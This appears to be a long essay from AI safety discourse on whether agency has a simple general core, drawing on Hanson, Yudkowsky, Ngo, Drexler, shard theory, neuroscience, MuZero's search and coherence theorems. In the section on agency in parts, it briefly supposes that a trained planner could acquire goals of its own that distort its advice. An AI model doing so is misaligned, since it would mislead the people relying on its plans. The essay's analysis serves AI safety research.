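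Hanson's main example in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) was Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and then use those to build even better ones. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. If a few key insights were enough, the team should have pulled far ahead. Instead, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights" that accumulate among many builders and users. Yudkowsky attributed the difference between Engelbart's team and the first human brains to feedback, meaning how quickly each gain helps to produce the next.

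Hanson thinks minds are like this too. In *Is The City-ularity Near?*, he compares a mind to a city, whose parts depend on each other so intricately that nobody knows enough to redesign the whole. A powerful general theory of minds would change this, but he sees no such theory. *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, notes on an interview with him by the research group AI Impacts, reports that he thinks intelligence consists of many tools that are not fully general. Most of the value in ordinary tools lies in the specific ones. A hammer is more general than a dentist's drill, but a dentist needs the drill. Hanson also suspects that academics are drawn to simple essences, whereas organisms and industries improve through many small changes.

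He asks how "lumpy" a design problem is, meaning how much depends on a few crucial choices. He accepts that big insights happen and that a few innovations have been unusually lumpy. He therefore holds the weak claim, in the version on which general principles exist but contribute little.

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat put a similar idea into practice with Cyc, a project that Hanson admired. Cyc was an attempt to write down common sense by hand as logical statements. Lenat thought that researchers paid too much attention to the architecture of AI systems, and that someone would eventually have to supply the content. His team wrote statements for four decades, but Cyc never became generally intelligent. Language models have since acquired far more common sense from a fairly simple design and an enormous amount of text.

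This outcome is evidence against the idea that people must build up competence one tool at a time. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that competence consists mostly of content, because the same design has no competence without the text it is trained on. A short training program can give a network a vast number of specific skills, so a learning procedure can be simple even when what it produces is not. The argument from human evolution has the same problem, because the small genetic difference between people and chimpanzees might have improved how we learn without supplying a planner.

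Early computer vision, like Cyc, relied on hand-built parts. *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency*, published in The Transmitter, recounts how David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the 1960s that some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges and others combine information over a wider area. Engineers then wrote separate programs to detect edges, infer shape from shading and estimate motion, hoping to combine them into a working vision system. For decades the results were brittle, and a change of lighting or a partly hidden object could make them fail. The article suggests that agency will be at least as hard, and that connecting modules for perception, planning and action is unlikely to produce robust goal-directed behaviour. If so, that is evidence against agency being a simple planner made of three modules, and equally against its being a collection of hand-made tricks.

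### Minsky's society

Sceptics also need to explain how a collection of parts could produce behaviour that looks like the work of a single planner. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, offered an explanation in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He proposed that a mind is made up of many small processes, each too simple to have a mind of its own.

His best-known example is a child building a tower of blocks. A process called Builder switches on three others: Begin, which chooses a place for the tower, Add, which puts on another block, and End, which stops the building when the tower is high enough. Add switches on Find, Get and Put, and Get switches on processes that move and close the hand. Together they build the tower, even though Find contains no information about towers and Builder has none about hands.

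Processes also compete. Builder is part of a larger process, Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep. If Builder has a long conflict with Wrecker, a rival process within Play, then Play weakens and the child goes to find food. In this account, the child switches activities without any process comparing the value of building with the value of eating.

Minsky thought the power of intelligence came from the diversity of its parts, not from one perfect principle. But his parts share some machinery. Find and Get would be useful for thousands of tasks besides building towers, and he gives an important role to what he calls a difference-engine, an idea he took from the General Problem Solver. So Minsky's society may include a small general planner among its many members. The book is also a proposal about how a mind could work, and nobody has built the whole society to test it.

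### Shard theory

In 2022, the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed a more recent theory of this kind, called shard theory. As *shard theory is it true for humans* explains, they hold that human values are "sets of contextually activated heuristics" and not a complicated set of drives written into our genes. Each of these, called a shard, is an influence on decisions that past rewards have built up and that only certain situations activate. AI developers often train their systems by reward too, so Turner and Pope think AI systems may come to have shards.

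Their example is a baby who likes juice. At first the baby waves its arms more or less at random, and one day a juice pouch ends up in its mouth. The taste of sugar sets off an innate reward circuit, which strengthens whatever brain activity led up to the drink. After several repetitions, the baby has a crude reflex to grab any pouch within reach. Meanwhile, its brain learns to predict what it will see and hear, and so builds a world model that includes juice. Activity that draws on this model leads to more juice than the reflex did, so reward strengthens that activity too. The baby begins to crawl toward pouches across the room, and later to look for pouches it can't see. The result is a juice shard, which responds to juice as the baby understands it and not simply to a sweet taste or to reward.

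The same baby will have other shards, such as one for being near its parents. Turner and Pope describe the shards as bidding for plans. A shard influences a shared planner in ways that led to reward in the past, for instance by bringing a memory of juice to mind. It doesn't usually search for a plan itself.

Suppose the baby can see a pouch on one side of the room and a parent on the other. The juice shard adds 3 points to any plan that leads to juice, and the parent shard adds 2 to any plan that leads to the parent, so the baby heads for the juice. Then someone covers the pouch with a cushion. The baby could still remember where the pouch is, but nothing brings juice to mind, so the juice shard stays inactive and the baby crawls to the parent. A planner with one fixed scale of value would still have gone for the juice, because it is no further away and tastes the same. The points are only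 illustrative, because the theory does not specify how the planner combines bids.

Shard theory is more compatible with a simple core than it seems, though it is often mentioned as the main alternative. It describes an agent with one world model and many values, or shards, which compete to influence the same planner. The theory therefore denies that an agent has a single fixed goal, but leaves open whether the planner is general or compact. It also predicts that some agents will become more unified. For example, a shard that favours health might lead someone to walk home by a route with no sweet shop. The craving for sweets is then not activated or reinforced by another purchase, so it gradually loses influence. Shards that plan ahead in this way should tend to take over from those that only react.

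The theory's biggest weakness is that nobody has a precise definition of a shard or a procedure for finding one in a brain or a network. Researchers have found trained networks that rely on many heuristics, but a heuristic isn't necessarily a shard. Critics also cite twin studies in which genes account for part of the variation in people's attitudes, whereas the theory attributes values mostly to experience. Turner answers that genes could affect how a brain learns without specifying what it comes to value. He may be right, but his answer makes the theory harder to test.

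### Evidence from brains

The lamprey, an eel-like fish whose ancestors separated from ours about 500 million years ago, chooses what to do through something close to a bidding system. Different regions of its brain drive different behaviours, such as tracking prey, fleeing and clinging to a rock. Each region sends a signal to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, and the signal is stronger when the behaviour is more urgent. The striatum and nearby structures, together called the basal ganglia, hold back every behaviour by default and release the one with the strongest signal. Mammals have the same basic circuit. If this picture is roughly right, vertebrates share a simple mechanism for choosing between behaviours, but the knowledge of how to carry out each one, such as how to track prey, is elsewhere in the brain.

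Mammals also seem to have more than one way of deciding how strongly to favour an action. In experiments published in 1982, Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets unattractive by following them with a nausea-inducing drug. When he tested the rats with the lever but no pellets, those with a little training pressed less. Pressing had never earned them a pellet they disliked, so they must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the pellets. Rats with much more training kept pressing. Psychologists call the first pattern goal-directed and the second habitual.

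Later researchers found that rats with damage to one part of the striatum stay goal-directed even after long training, while rats with damage to a neighbouring part behave habitually even after short training. This is good evidence that rats, at least, have two controllers that depend on different tissue. Several attempts to produce habits in people through long training have failed.

The standard test for people is the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. On each turn, a player chooses between options A and B. Option A leads to room 1 on 70% of turns and to room 2 on the rest, while B does the reverse. In the room, the player makes another choice and may win some money, with odds that drift over time.

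The revealing turns are the ones on which something unusual happens. Suppose that both rooms have seemed worth 0.4 of a coin. The player chooses A, lands in room 2 against the odds, and wins a coin. A habitual controller, also called model-free, strengthens the choice that came before the reward. If it moves its estimate a third of the way toward what happened, A rises from 0.4 to 0.6 while B stays at 0.4, so it chooses A again. A model-based controller uses its knowledge of where the options lead. It raises its estimate of room 2 from 0.4 to 0.6 and then works out the value of each option:

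- A: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46
- B: 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54

It switches to B, which is the better way to get back to room 2. The two controllers agree after a usual move and disagree after an unusual one:

| What happened after choosing A | Habitual controller favours | Model-based controller favours |
|---|---|---|
| Usual room, win | A | A |
| Usual room, no win | B | B |
| Unusual room, win | A | B |
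| Unusual room, no win | B | A |

People's choices showed a mixture of the two patterns. Other experimenters found that players who did a second task at the same time relied more on habit, as expected if looking ahead takes effort.

The mixture doesn't prove that people have two separate mechanisms. Daw and colleagues scanned their players' brains and found both kinds of calculation reflected in the same part of the striatum, where they had expected only the habitual kind. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported in 2020 that players with fuller instructions made almost entirely model-based choices, so some choices that looked habitual may have come from confusion about the rules. The test can also overstate planning. A player following the rule "after a win in room 2, choose B" would match much of the model-based column without looking ahead.

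Together, these experiments count against the idea that one mechanism accounts for everything a capable animal does, but they count at least as much against the strong claim. A rat that stops pressing as soon as it has reason to dislike the pellets has adapted its behaviour to a changed goal without practice. This is a small example of retargeting, which a bundle of fixed habits couldn't do.

The best evidence for shared machinery comes from the multiple-demand network, a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes. In 2013 Evelina Fedorenko, John Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher scanned people doing seven tasks, including arithmetic and remembering locations. Much the same regions became more active in the harder version of each task. Damage to these regions also lowers people's scores on unfamiliar problems more than similar damage elsewhere in the brain does. These results fit the old finding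 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

Duncan suggests that the network breaks a complex task into parts and brings together what each part requires. If he is right, the network does something very like setting subgoals, and people have at least one component of a general planner. But a brain scan measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue, each with hundreds of thousands of neurons, so quite different circuits could produce the same image. The network might instead do something more limited that every hard task needs, such as keeping the instructions in mind. Other regions also handle much of the processing. Those that handle language, for example, respond strongly to sentences and hardly at all to sums.

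Some patients show that even a good score on such problems isn't enough for agency. In 1991 Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three people with frontal lobe damage who did well on intelligence tests and most standard laboratory tasks but had great trouble organising an afternoon. When the researchers sent them out with a short list of errands, they broke simple rules, worked inefficiently and left errands undone.

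## Views in between: agency in degrees, in parts, or as a small planner over learned knowledge

The patients who did well on intelligence tests but couldn't manage an afternoon's errands had only some of what agency requires. Several views of agency allow for such cases without denying that capable agents share machinery. Some people think agency comes in degrees, and that training largely determines how much of it a system has. Others think it has separable parts, which different systems can supply. Still others accept that there is a simple planner but think most of an agent's competence lies in the learned knowledge the planner uses. These views are compatible, and some people hold more than one.

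### Agency in degrees

Richard Ngo defended the graded view in his 2021 debates with Yudkowsky. He thought that a system could have a little or a lot of the ability to reason about its effects on the world, and that its training data might determine how much. So developers might build systems that understand the world much better than people do but are much less agentic.

Ngo gave the example of an AI scientist. Suppose developers train a system on experiments lasting a few hours or days, and it becomes very good at finding patterns in the results. Then they leave it running for a month, and it forgets what it was doing, much as GPT-3 lost track of a long text. The system would be a poor agent over a month, even though it could reason in powerful and general ways over an afternoon. Ngo thought it would forget because long-term memory is a specific skill that nobody had trained it in.

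Ngo's best argument was that people became agentic under unusual conditions. Our ancestors had to survive all day in a dangerous environment and compete for power in their tribes. The human genome also passes on very little of what parents know, so each child has to learn afresh, which favours being able to handle new tasks. A network trained to do mathematics faces neither pressure. Yudkowsky accepted the point about the genome, but one commentator doubted it because much of our DNA seems to do nothing, and evolution could apparently have used that space to pass on more knowledge. Even without that point, Ngo's argument gives a reason not to assume that abilities which occur together in people will occur together in AI systems.

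Yudkowsky replied that how much of an ability a system has matters less than the machinery it needs to have any. In the sixteenth century, he said, making one mRNA vaccine would have been nearly as hard as making a hundred. He also doubted that limits on memory during training would still apply afterwards. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (short chunks of text), turned out to be able to use about 4,000. Another factor of ten wouldn't have surprised him, and would have surprised Ngo only a little. This weakens the example of the AI scientist, though using a longer text is much easier than keeping to a purpose for a month.

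In the 2022 interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Filan compared Ngo's view to a set of sliders, including self-awareness, planning, choosing actions by their consequences, coherence and flexibility. A system can be high on some and low on others. Ngo said that he and Yudkowsky agreed more than their debate suggested. He accepted that at very high levels of intelligence, it becomes unnatural for a system to reason about everything else as a means to its ends but not people. But he asked "how tight is this abstraction?", meaning how far these properties go together in systems only somewhat better than people. He expected AI systems to outdo people at tasks lasting minutes or hours before tasks lasting six months, with each tenfold increase in length about as hard as the one before. Measured task lengths have since grown step by step, which fits his view but leaves open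 whether a shared mechanism is behind the growth.

### One powerful abstraction

When Ngo and Yudkowsky resumed their debate, Ngo argued that Yudkowsky's early writings had relied too heavily on one powerful abstraction, recursive self-improvement, which was the subject of his debate with Hanson. AI had since advanced enormously simply because developers trained larger networks with more computing power. Ngo suspected that Yudkowsky was now making the same mistake with "consequentialism", Yudkowsky's term for selecting actions by their outcomes. The idea might be correct and still be a poor guide to the systems that people build first, because so many other things affect those systems.

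Yudkowsky answered that "the real world is messy" doesn't help unless we can infer from it which way a prediction will be wrong. Ngo thought we could, because messiness makes an abstraction apply less well. Yudkowsky also distinguished a wrong argument from a correct argument about the wrong subject. Suppose a company worries about how its app will handle a million users, then fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build it. Its ideas about serving a million users may still have been sound. Similarly, he said, large networks provided a route to powerful AI without self-improvement, but that didn't refute his argument about self-improvement.

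Ngo replied that anyone who bases a forecast on such an argument also assumes that nothing else will matter more, and that the forecast is wrong if something else does. Yudkowsky agreed but added that expecting a surprise is no reason to expect a helpful one.

Ngo then asked what expected utility theory had successfully predicted, since a deep theory of agents should reveal something new about the agents we already know. Yudkowsky offered very simple predictions, such as that people want some things more than others, and that they look for another way to make money if a regulation blocks one. He said that natural selection and humans are our only two major examples of general optimisation, so we have to judge a theory by how well it explains what we have already seen.

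I think Ngo was right to be dissatisfied. A slightly agentic system would fit these predictions as well as a highly agentic one, so testing them can't settle whether agency comes in degrees. But his own view has a similar weakness, because it fits almost any result unless it predicts how far an ability will extend beyond the training that produced it.

Ngo said that evolution shaped human goal-directedness for a different environment, so it should carry over only where the new environment is strongly similar or where people reflect on what they are doing. Yudkowsky disagreed: "The human brain is large but the coherence in it is simple." In his view, a simple pattern can extend to situations that are only weakly similar. In this version of the simple core, most of an agent can be complicated and specific, as long as something simple explains why it all works together.

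### From heuristics to search

The graded view can also describe the mechanism inside a system. Many systems may fall between a pure bundle of heuristics and a general planner, using a little search. For example, a language model trained further on chess might learn to represent the board and use simple rules to look through a few possible moves. As its tasks became more varied, its heuristics would apply less often and it would gain more from searching. Training might then extend the search to more decisions, until the system used it for almost all of them.

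Yudkowsky's own description of a cat fits this picture. When a cat fails to catch a mouse, small changes all over its brain make the next attempt better. Later the cat may simply look up the adjusted patterns, which work together because past attempts at catching mice shaped them all. He concedes that this makes it hard to point to the part of the cat that pursues goals. People do more explicit searching, which he thinks is part of why people, unlike cats, have spaceships.

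The maze from the beginning shows how planning can develop gradually. Suppose we give the rule-following walker a map but let it look only a few junctions ahead. It avoids short dead ends but still enters long ones. As we extend its view, it becomes more like the path-search program, and there is no obvious moment at which it starts to plan.

The main objection to the idea of a smooth spectrum is that a system just short of general-purpose search may lack the property that makes such search important. Depth of search comes in degrees, and so does the share of decisions that a system makes by searching. But a chess program that searches 30 moves ahead is no closer to planning a holiday than one that searches three. The step from searching in one domain to searching in any domain that the system can model might be much more abrupt.

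### Agency in parts

People who think agency has parts usually name four: goals, situational awareness, planning capacity and implementation capacity. Situational awareness means knowing enough about one's circumstances to act sensibly. Planning capacity is the ability to turn a goal and a description of the situation into a good action. Implementation capacity is the means of carrying out that action, such as hands, money or access to a computer.

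A healthy adult has all four, but people often divide them up:

| Arrangement | What the person being helped supplies | What the helper supplies |
|---|---|---|
| A coach advises a client | Goals, situational awareness, action | Planning |
| A doctor diagnoses a patient and prescribes treatment at home | Goals, action | Situational awareness, planning |
| A web designer works to an employer's brief | Goals, the choice of task, knowledge of why it matters | Detailed planning, local knowledge, action |
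| A doctor follows the wishes of a patient in a coma | Goals | Everything else |

AI systems can take any of the helper's roles. A map application plans routes for people who choose their own destinations. A chatbot can suggest a plan for almost anything, although its plans are not always good.

The best argument for this view is that planning for a goal doesn't seem to require having that goal. A homeowner can work out how a burglar would get in without wanting to commit a burglary. So a system could in principle provide excellent plans without having aims of its own. In practice, developers might find it hard to train a strong planner without accidentally giving it goals, which could distort its advice.

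But separating the parts doesn't show that there is no simple core. If one part can plan for any goal that somebody writes down, that part is a general planner, wherever the goals come from. Yudkowsky made a similar point when Ngo imagined a system that only planned for hypothetical situations. If someone gives this system a description of the actual world, it will produce a plan for the actual world without any internal change. Yudkowsky granted that there is a real difference between writing a plan and carrying it out, but a fairly simple program can pass the plan to something that acts on it.

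### Comprehensive AI Services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the most developed account of divided agency. Drexler proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation and engineering design, most of which perform bounded tasks. He called this model Comprehensive AI Services. The collection as a whole has general intelligence because one of its services is developing new services. Some services may be agents, but on this account making AI more capable doesn't require a single general agent.

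Suppose a hospital wants a system to schedule its operating theatres. One service interprets the request and asks the staff what they need. Others suggest designs, train a scheduler, test it, monitor it in use and improve it from feedback. Together they can meet a new need without any one of them being able to do everything. For example, no single service has to be able both to develop AI systems and to run a hospital.

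Drexler's best example is translation. An excellent translation system would need to know a lot about history, psychology and chemistry, but its task is only to turn one text into another. If developers train it to translate well and efficiently, the training will favour using that knowledge for translation and nothing else. So a system can have a very broad world model without broad goals or long-term plans. Drexler concludes that intense training for a bounded task tends to restrict what a system does.

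He also separates learning from competence. A learning algorithm can produce a service and then play no part in running it, much as a factory isn't inside the cars it makes. The research tasks that people still do can be automated like other human tasks, so AI can speed up its own development without any single system rewriting itself.

The main objection is that parts work better when they develop together. Ngo told Filan that training is very effective when developers use one feedback signal to adjust a whole system. The parts then adapt to each other, so he expected one system to be much more efficient than many systems trying to cooperate.

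Engineering projects provide some support for this. One critic of dividing up tasks used to work in a team that invented new devices. He often designed algorithms, read laser specifications and worked out what users needed, although he wasn't the best person for any of these jobs. Sometimes the solution to a problem with the laser was a different algorithm, and somebody had to know about both to see it. Large organisations have the same difficulty, because new problems are hard to divide into pieces that people can solve without knowing much about the other pieces.

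Drexler replies that developers can train each service as a whole, and that broad ability consists of many tasks of the kind a service performs. He and Ngo therefore agree that training a whole system together works well, but disagree about how large the system can get before it is better to divide the work.

Developments since 2019 give some support to both. One language model can now translate, write software and answer medical questions, so developers don't need a separate system for each service. But companies connect these models to search engines, databases and programs that check the models' work, and they still mostly develop a model before customers use it.

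### A small planner over learned knowledge

On the small-planner view, modern AI and most human thought get their power from compressing data and recognising patterns. Deliberate planning is a set of fairly simple routines that direct these learned patterns toward something useful, much as a well-chosen instruction directs a language model. If this view is right, someone can build an agent by adding a simple program to a model that is already highly competent.

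Today's AI agents look a good deal like this. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as a learned model joined to an engineered program, the scaffold. It calls the boundary between them a "Cartesian cut", after Descartes's division of mind from body. A minimal scaffold takes only a few lines:

```
history = goal + descriptions of the available tools
repeat up to 50 times:
    reply = model(history)
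    if reply is a final answer: return it
    result = run the tool that reply asks for
    history = history + reply + result
```

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why a test is failing. The scaffold sends the model the request and a list of tools, such as tools for opening files and running code. The model outputs text requesting a particular file. The scaffold detects the request, checks that the model has permission, opens the file and adds its contents to the history. It then sends the longer history to the model, which outputs another request. This continues until the model gives an answer or the scaffold reaches its limit.

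A practical scaffold also determines what to keep when the history gets too long, what to do when a tool fails, and which actions need a person's approval. These choices affect performance. As *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* notes, even superficial changes to a prompt's format can alter what the agent does, and a poor scaffold can make a model look less capable than it is.

Yet the loop above contains no world model and compares no outcomes, so it is hardly a planner. The same loop would achieve nothing if it were connected to a model that produced gibberish. The model supplies the knowledge of which file to open, what an error message means and what to try next. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* traces much of this knowledge to the text and code that people write, which already contain solutions, procedures and corrected mistakes. By learning to predict such records, a model learns a lot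 about how people carry out tasks, without having to discover it by trial and error.

A simple scaffold doesn't prove that an agent's planner is small, because the model inside might have learned its own planner. Evidence for the small-planner view is easier to interpret when engineers wrote the planner.

### Planners that engineers write

DeepMind's 2019 program MuZero plays Go, chess, the Japanese game shogi and dozens of Atari video games. It learns to predict how a game will develop, how good a position is and which moves look promising. Its engineers wrote the planner, a tree search that tries out sequences of moves in the learned model and concentrates on the better ones. Ngo told Filan that this kind of search seems very hard for a network to learn, so it makes sense to build it in where it helps.

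At each point in an imagined game, the search picks the move with the highest score. Leaving out a factor that sets the balance between the two terms, the score of move a is:

score(a) = Q(a) + P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value of the continuations that the search has tried after move a, and P(a) is the network's first impression of how promising the move is. N is the number of continuations tried so far from this position, and n(a) is the number of those that began with a. Suppose that the search has tried 16 continuations, so √N is 4, and that an untried move has a Q of 0:

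| Move | Q | P | n | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.6 | 11 | 0.50 + 0.6 × 4/12 = 0.70 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.55 + 0.3 × 4/6 = 0.75 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 + 0.1 × 4/1 = 0.40 |

The search tries B next. The network initially rated B lower than A, but B has had slightly better results and fewer trials. The search has not yet tried C because the network gave it a low initial rating. After many more trials, MuZero plays the move it has tried most often.

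This is a compact planning mechanism, and it works for many games with little change. But P comes from the network, and Q averages the network's evaluations and predictions. If the network has learned nothing about Go, we have no reason to expect the formula to produce good play.

Ratings for AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program with a similar search, show how much each part contributes. On the scale its developers used, a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with its search and 3,055 when the network chose moves alone. The search therefore matters a great deal, since without it the program would lose to its full version almost every time. Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs before the AlphaGo series, used a similar tree search with far less knowledge to guide it, and its rating was about 1,900. That is more than 3,000 points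 below the full AlphaGo Zero, so the planner explains little of AlphaGo Zero's strength.

The learned knowledge also makes such a program hard to retarget as a whole, even though its planner is retargetable. Suppose we want MuZero to aim for the most pawns after ten moves of chess instead of winning. The search formula could stay the same, but we would have to retrain the network or replace its evaluations, because it has learned to evaluate positions by who is likely to win.

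Yudkowsky pointed out in 2021 that an engineer could make MuZero search more deeply but couldn't do the same with GPT-3. Developers have since trained language models that reason at greater length before answering, so the contrast is now weaker.

A deeper objection to the small-planner view is that a system may need agency to acquire its knowledge. Nobody had the concept of information entropy until Claude Shannon introduced it in 1948 to measure information. To arrive at a new concept, a person has to choose what to read, which analogy to pursue and when to give up on an idea. Each thought opens up further thoughts, as moves do in a game, and the thinker often learns only later which ones were worthwhile. If this is right, we can't collect a large store of knowledge first and add a planner at the end.

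AlphaGo Zero is an example of this. It started from random play and studied no human games. Its search found moves better than the network's first choices, and training adjusted the network to prefer those moves, which improved the next round of searching. The small planner helped produce nearly all the knowledge the finished program relied on. In the Atari games, MuZero's developers found that the trained network played well even when they cut the search to a single step, and they suggested that it had absorbed the benefits of searching.

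## Does goal-directed behaviour require an agent inside?

MuZero's network played Atari games with almost no search, but an observer who saw only the games might have taken it for a planner. Does reliably reaching goals require a particular internal structure? If it does, we should expect very capable AI systems to contain planners, however developers train them. If it doesn't, the case for a simple core depends on what training favours and on what researchers find inside networks.

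Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at MIRI, asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He used "architecture" to mean roughly what Altair calls agent structure. He didn't think the question was well specified, but he hoped that trying to make the answer "yes" would show what the terms ought to mean.

The obvious counterexample is a giant lookup table. It resembles the first maze program, with an entry for every sequence of observations the system could receive, so it could copy any agent's behaviour without modelling or comparing anything. But if the system receives one of ten possible observations at each step, a table covering 50 steps needs about 10^50 entries, and random entries would almost never produce competent behaviour.

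Garrabrant answered that the agent may be in the table's causal history. Perhaps the only way to get a good table is to run something that models the world and searches. He therefore widened the conjecture to cover whatever produced the program and whatever brought it to our attention. A program that prints every possible table will print the good ones too, but picking one out may take an agent.

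Some familiar systems fit this description. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, estimates from experience how valuable each action is in each state. When training stops, the result is a fixed policy, a table of which action to take in each state. Vanessa Kosoy counts Q-learning as an agent but not the resulting policy, because she thinks an agent must be able to learn about its environment and use what it learns.

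Evolution is a harder case. According to a famous report, the digger wasp *Sphex* drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, goes in to check the burrow, and comes out to fetch the cricket. If someone moves the cricket an inch while she is inside, she drags it back and checks the burrow again, and she will repeat this many times. One could say that the wasp is part of a larger agent that includes evolution, and that the search took place over her ancestors' lives. Garrabrant was willing to count evolution, although he suspected that evolution alone couldn't produce behaviour much more sophisticated than this. Others don't consider evolution an agent, so they see an ant colony as a counterexample.

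Widening the conjecture makes it easier to defend but less useful. If all of a system's planning happened during training, the system can't plan for a new goal afterwards, any more than the wasp can skip an inspection. To predict what an AI system will do in a new situation, we need to know what the system itself contains.

### Outcome pumps and consequentialists

The AI safety researcher Ramana Kumar distinguished outcome pumps from consequentialists. An outcome pump is a system that reliably brings about some outcome from many starting points. We judge whether a system does this by our own view of what else could have happened. A consequentialist uses its own model of what could happen to predict the results of its possible actions, then compares them and chooses.

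A competent consequentialist is an outcome pump if its goal is achievable. Kumar understood MIRI to be making the more substantial claim that outcome pumps are consequentialists, because nothing else could work as one. He noted exceptions such as fires and black holes. A fire reduces almost any forest to ash without predicting anything. So the claim needs some restriction, perhaps to systems that cope with obstacles or that can switch to a different target.

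Yudkowsky replied that Kumar should forget about consequentialists for now and think about powerful outcome pumps. He thought we should understand the work before trying to understand the engines that do it. He allowed that a particular person in particular circumstances might do some of this work without the usual side effects, but he expected the explanation to depend on the details of that person and not to apply to more general engines.

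One objection is that people may have arrived at the concept of work by studying engines. History supports this, since Sadi Carnot analysed steam engines in 1824, about a quarter of a century before the general laws of thermodynamics. Yudkowsky's order of study also leaves Kumar's question open. Physicists can calculate how much work an engine does without knowing whether it has pistons, but whether a network contains a search is a question about its internal workings.

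### Coherence arguments

Yudkowsky's reason for expecting powerful outcome pumps to have something in common is coherence. The simplest argument for it is the money pump. Suppose that a buyer is comparing three phones, which rank as follows:

| Feature | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | A | B | C |
| Camera | B | C | A |
| Screen | C | A | B |

She prefers whichever of two phones is better on at least two features, and will pay £5 to swap to a phone she prefers. As a result, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If she starts with A, a trader can sell her C for A and £5, then B for C and £5, then A for B and £5. She now has the phone she started with and £15 less, and the trader can begin again. No utility function fits her preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself.

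The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns choices between lotteries, which give each outcome a known probability. It assumes that the agent's preferences have four properties:

- The agent can compare any two lotteries, even if only to call them equally good.
- Its preferences never go round in a circle.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Mixing the same third lottery into two options, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one it prefers.

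The theorem's conclusion is that there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. For example, suppose a different buyer prefers A to B and B to C, and thinks B is as good as a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. We can set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, which makes u(B) = 0.7. She must then prefer B to a coin flip between A and C, since the flip has an expected utility of only 0.5.

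Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to every complete history of the world in which the robot twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to all others. So the coherence arguments can't show that a system has goals in any interesting sense unless we limit what its utility function may be about.

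Defenders reply that the limit is usually obvious. If the phone buyer cares about phones and money, she has lost £15, and it doesn't help to say that she might have wanted to trade in circles. Kosoy has proposed a more general answer based on description length. Roughly, a policy is goal-directed if it does well at a goal that takes far fewer bits to write down than any policy that does equally well. "Win at chess" is a short goal that needs a long policy, but twitching is so simple that no goal explains it more briefly. This answers Shah's example, but it relies heavily on the condition about description length, which doesn't follow from coherence alone.

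In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley made a different objection, that the theorems don't prove what people claim. MIRI's writers had cited them to show that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will pursue dominated strategies, meaning that it ends up worse off by its own standards than it could have been. But the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem only derives a utility function from the four properties. The claim that an agent without those properties will pursue dominated strategies needs a separate argument, and Thornley thinks that argument fails for the first property. An agent that can't rank some options can protect itself with a rule, much as the writer choosing between careers did. Thornley's rule is never to choose anything worse than an option one has already turned down. Sami Petersen later proved formally that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid dominated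 strategies.

The missing argument might come from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who defended the properties with money pumps in 2022. But he assumed that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen. Thornley's rule breaks this assumption, since the agent has to remember what it turned down. The dispute is then about whether a rational agent may let its past choices constrain it, which people have debated for decades.

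In another reply, from 2023, Wentworth and David Lorell compare an agent with gaps in its preferences to a committee whose members can each veto a trade. Suppose one trade would give Ann 3 points and take 1 from Bob, another would do the reverse, and a coin flip decides which comes up. Bob would veto the first and Ann the second, so neither would gain anything. If they agree in advance to accept either trade, each expects to gain 1 point, and the committee behaves as though it had a single scale of value. This gives some agents a reason to fill the gaps in their preferences, but only if they can foresee such opportunities and bind themselves to the agreement.

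Agents that trade or plan over long periods seem to face real pressure to be coherent, though less than MIRI's writers suggested. Even complete coherence would reveal little about an agent's insides, as the lookup table for a fixed maze showed. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about a theorem by Leonard Savage, which derives an agent's beliefs as well as its utilities from its preferences. We may be able to fit beliefs and a utility function even to a policy that acts at random, although acting at random doesn't require learning anything about the world.

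### From regulators to causal models

Other theorems are attempts to derive what a system must contain from the fact that it succeeds. The best known is the good regulator theorem, which the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. In their summary, every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues explain that the theorem establishes much less. Under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy, which means it always responds to a given state in the same way. Conant and Ashby interpret this policy as a model.

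But the policy may respond to every state in the same way. If an open valve keeps a tank empty however much water flows in, the best regulator always leaves the valve open. It counts as a model of the tank under Conant and Ashby's theorem, though it contains no information about the water.

A more recent approach is to work out what an agent must know to succeed in many different circumstances. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that adapts well to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it, regardless of how it learned. Their proof covers decisions that don't affect the facts in question, such as a diagnosis.

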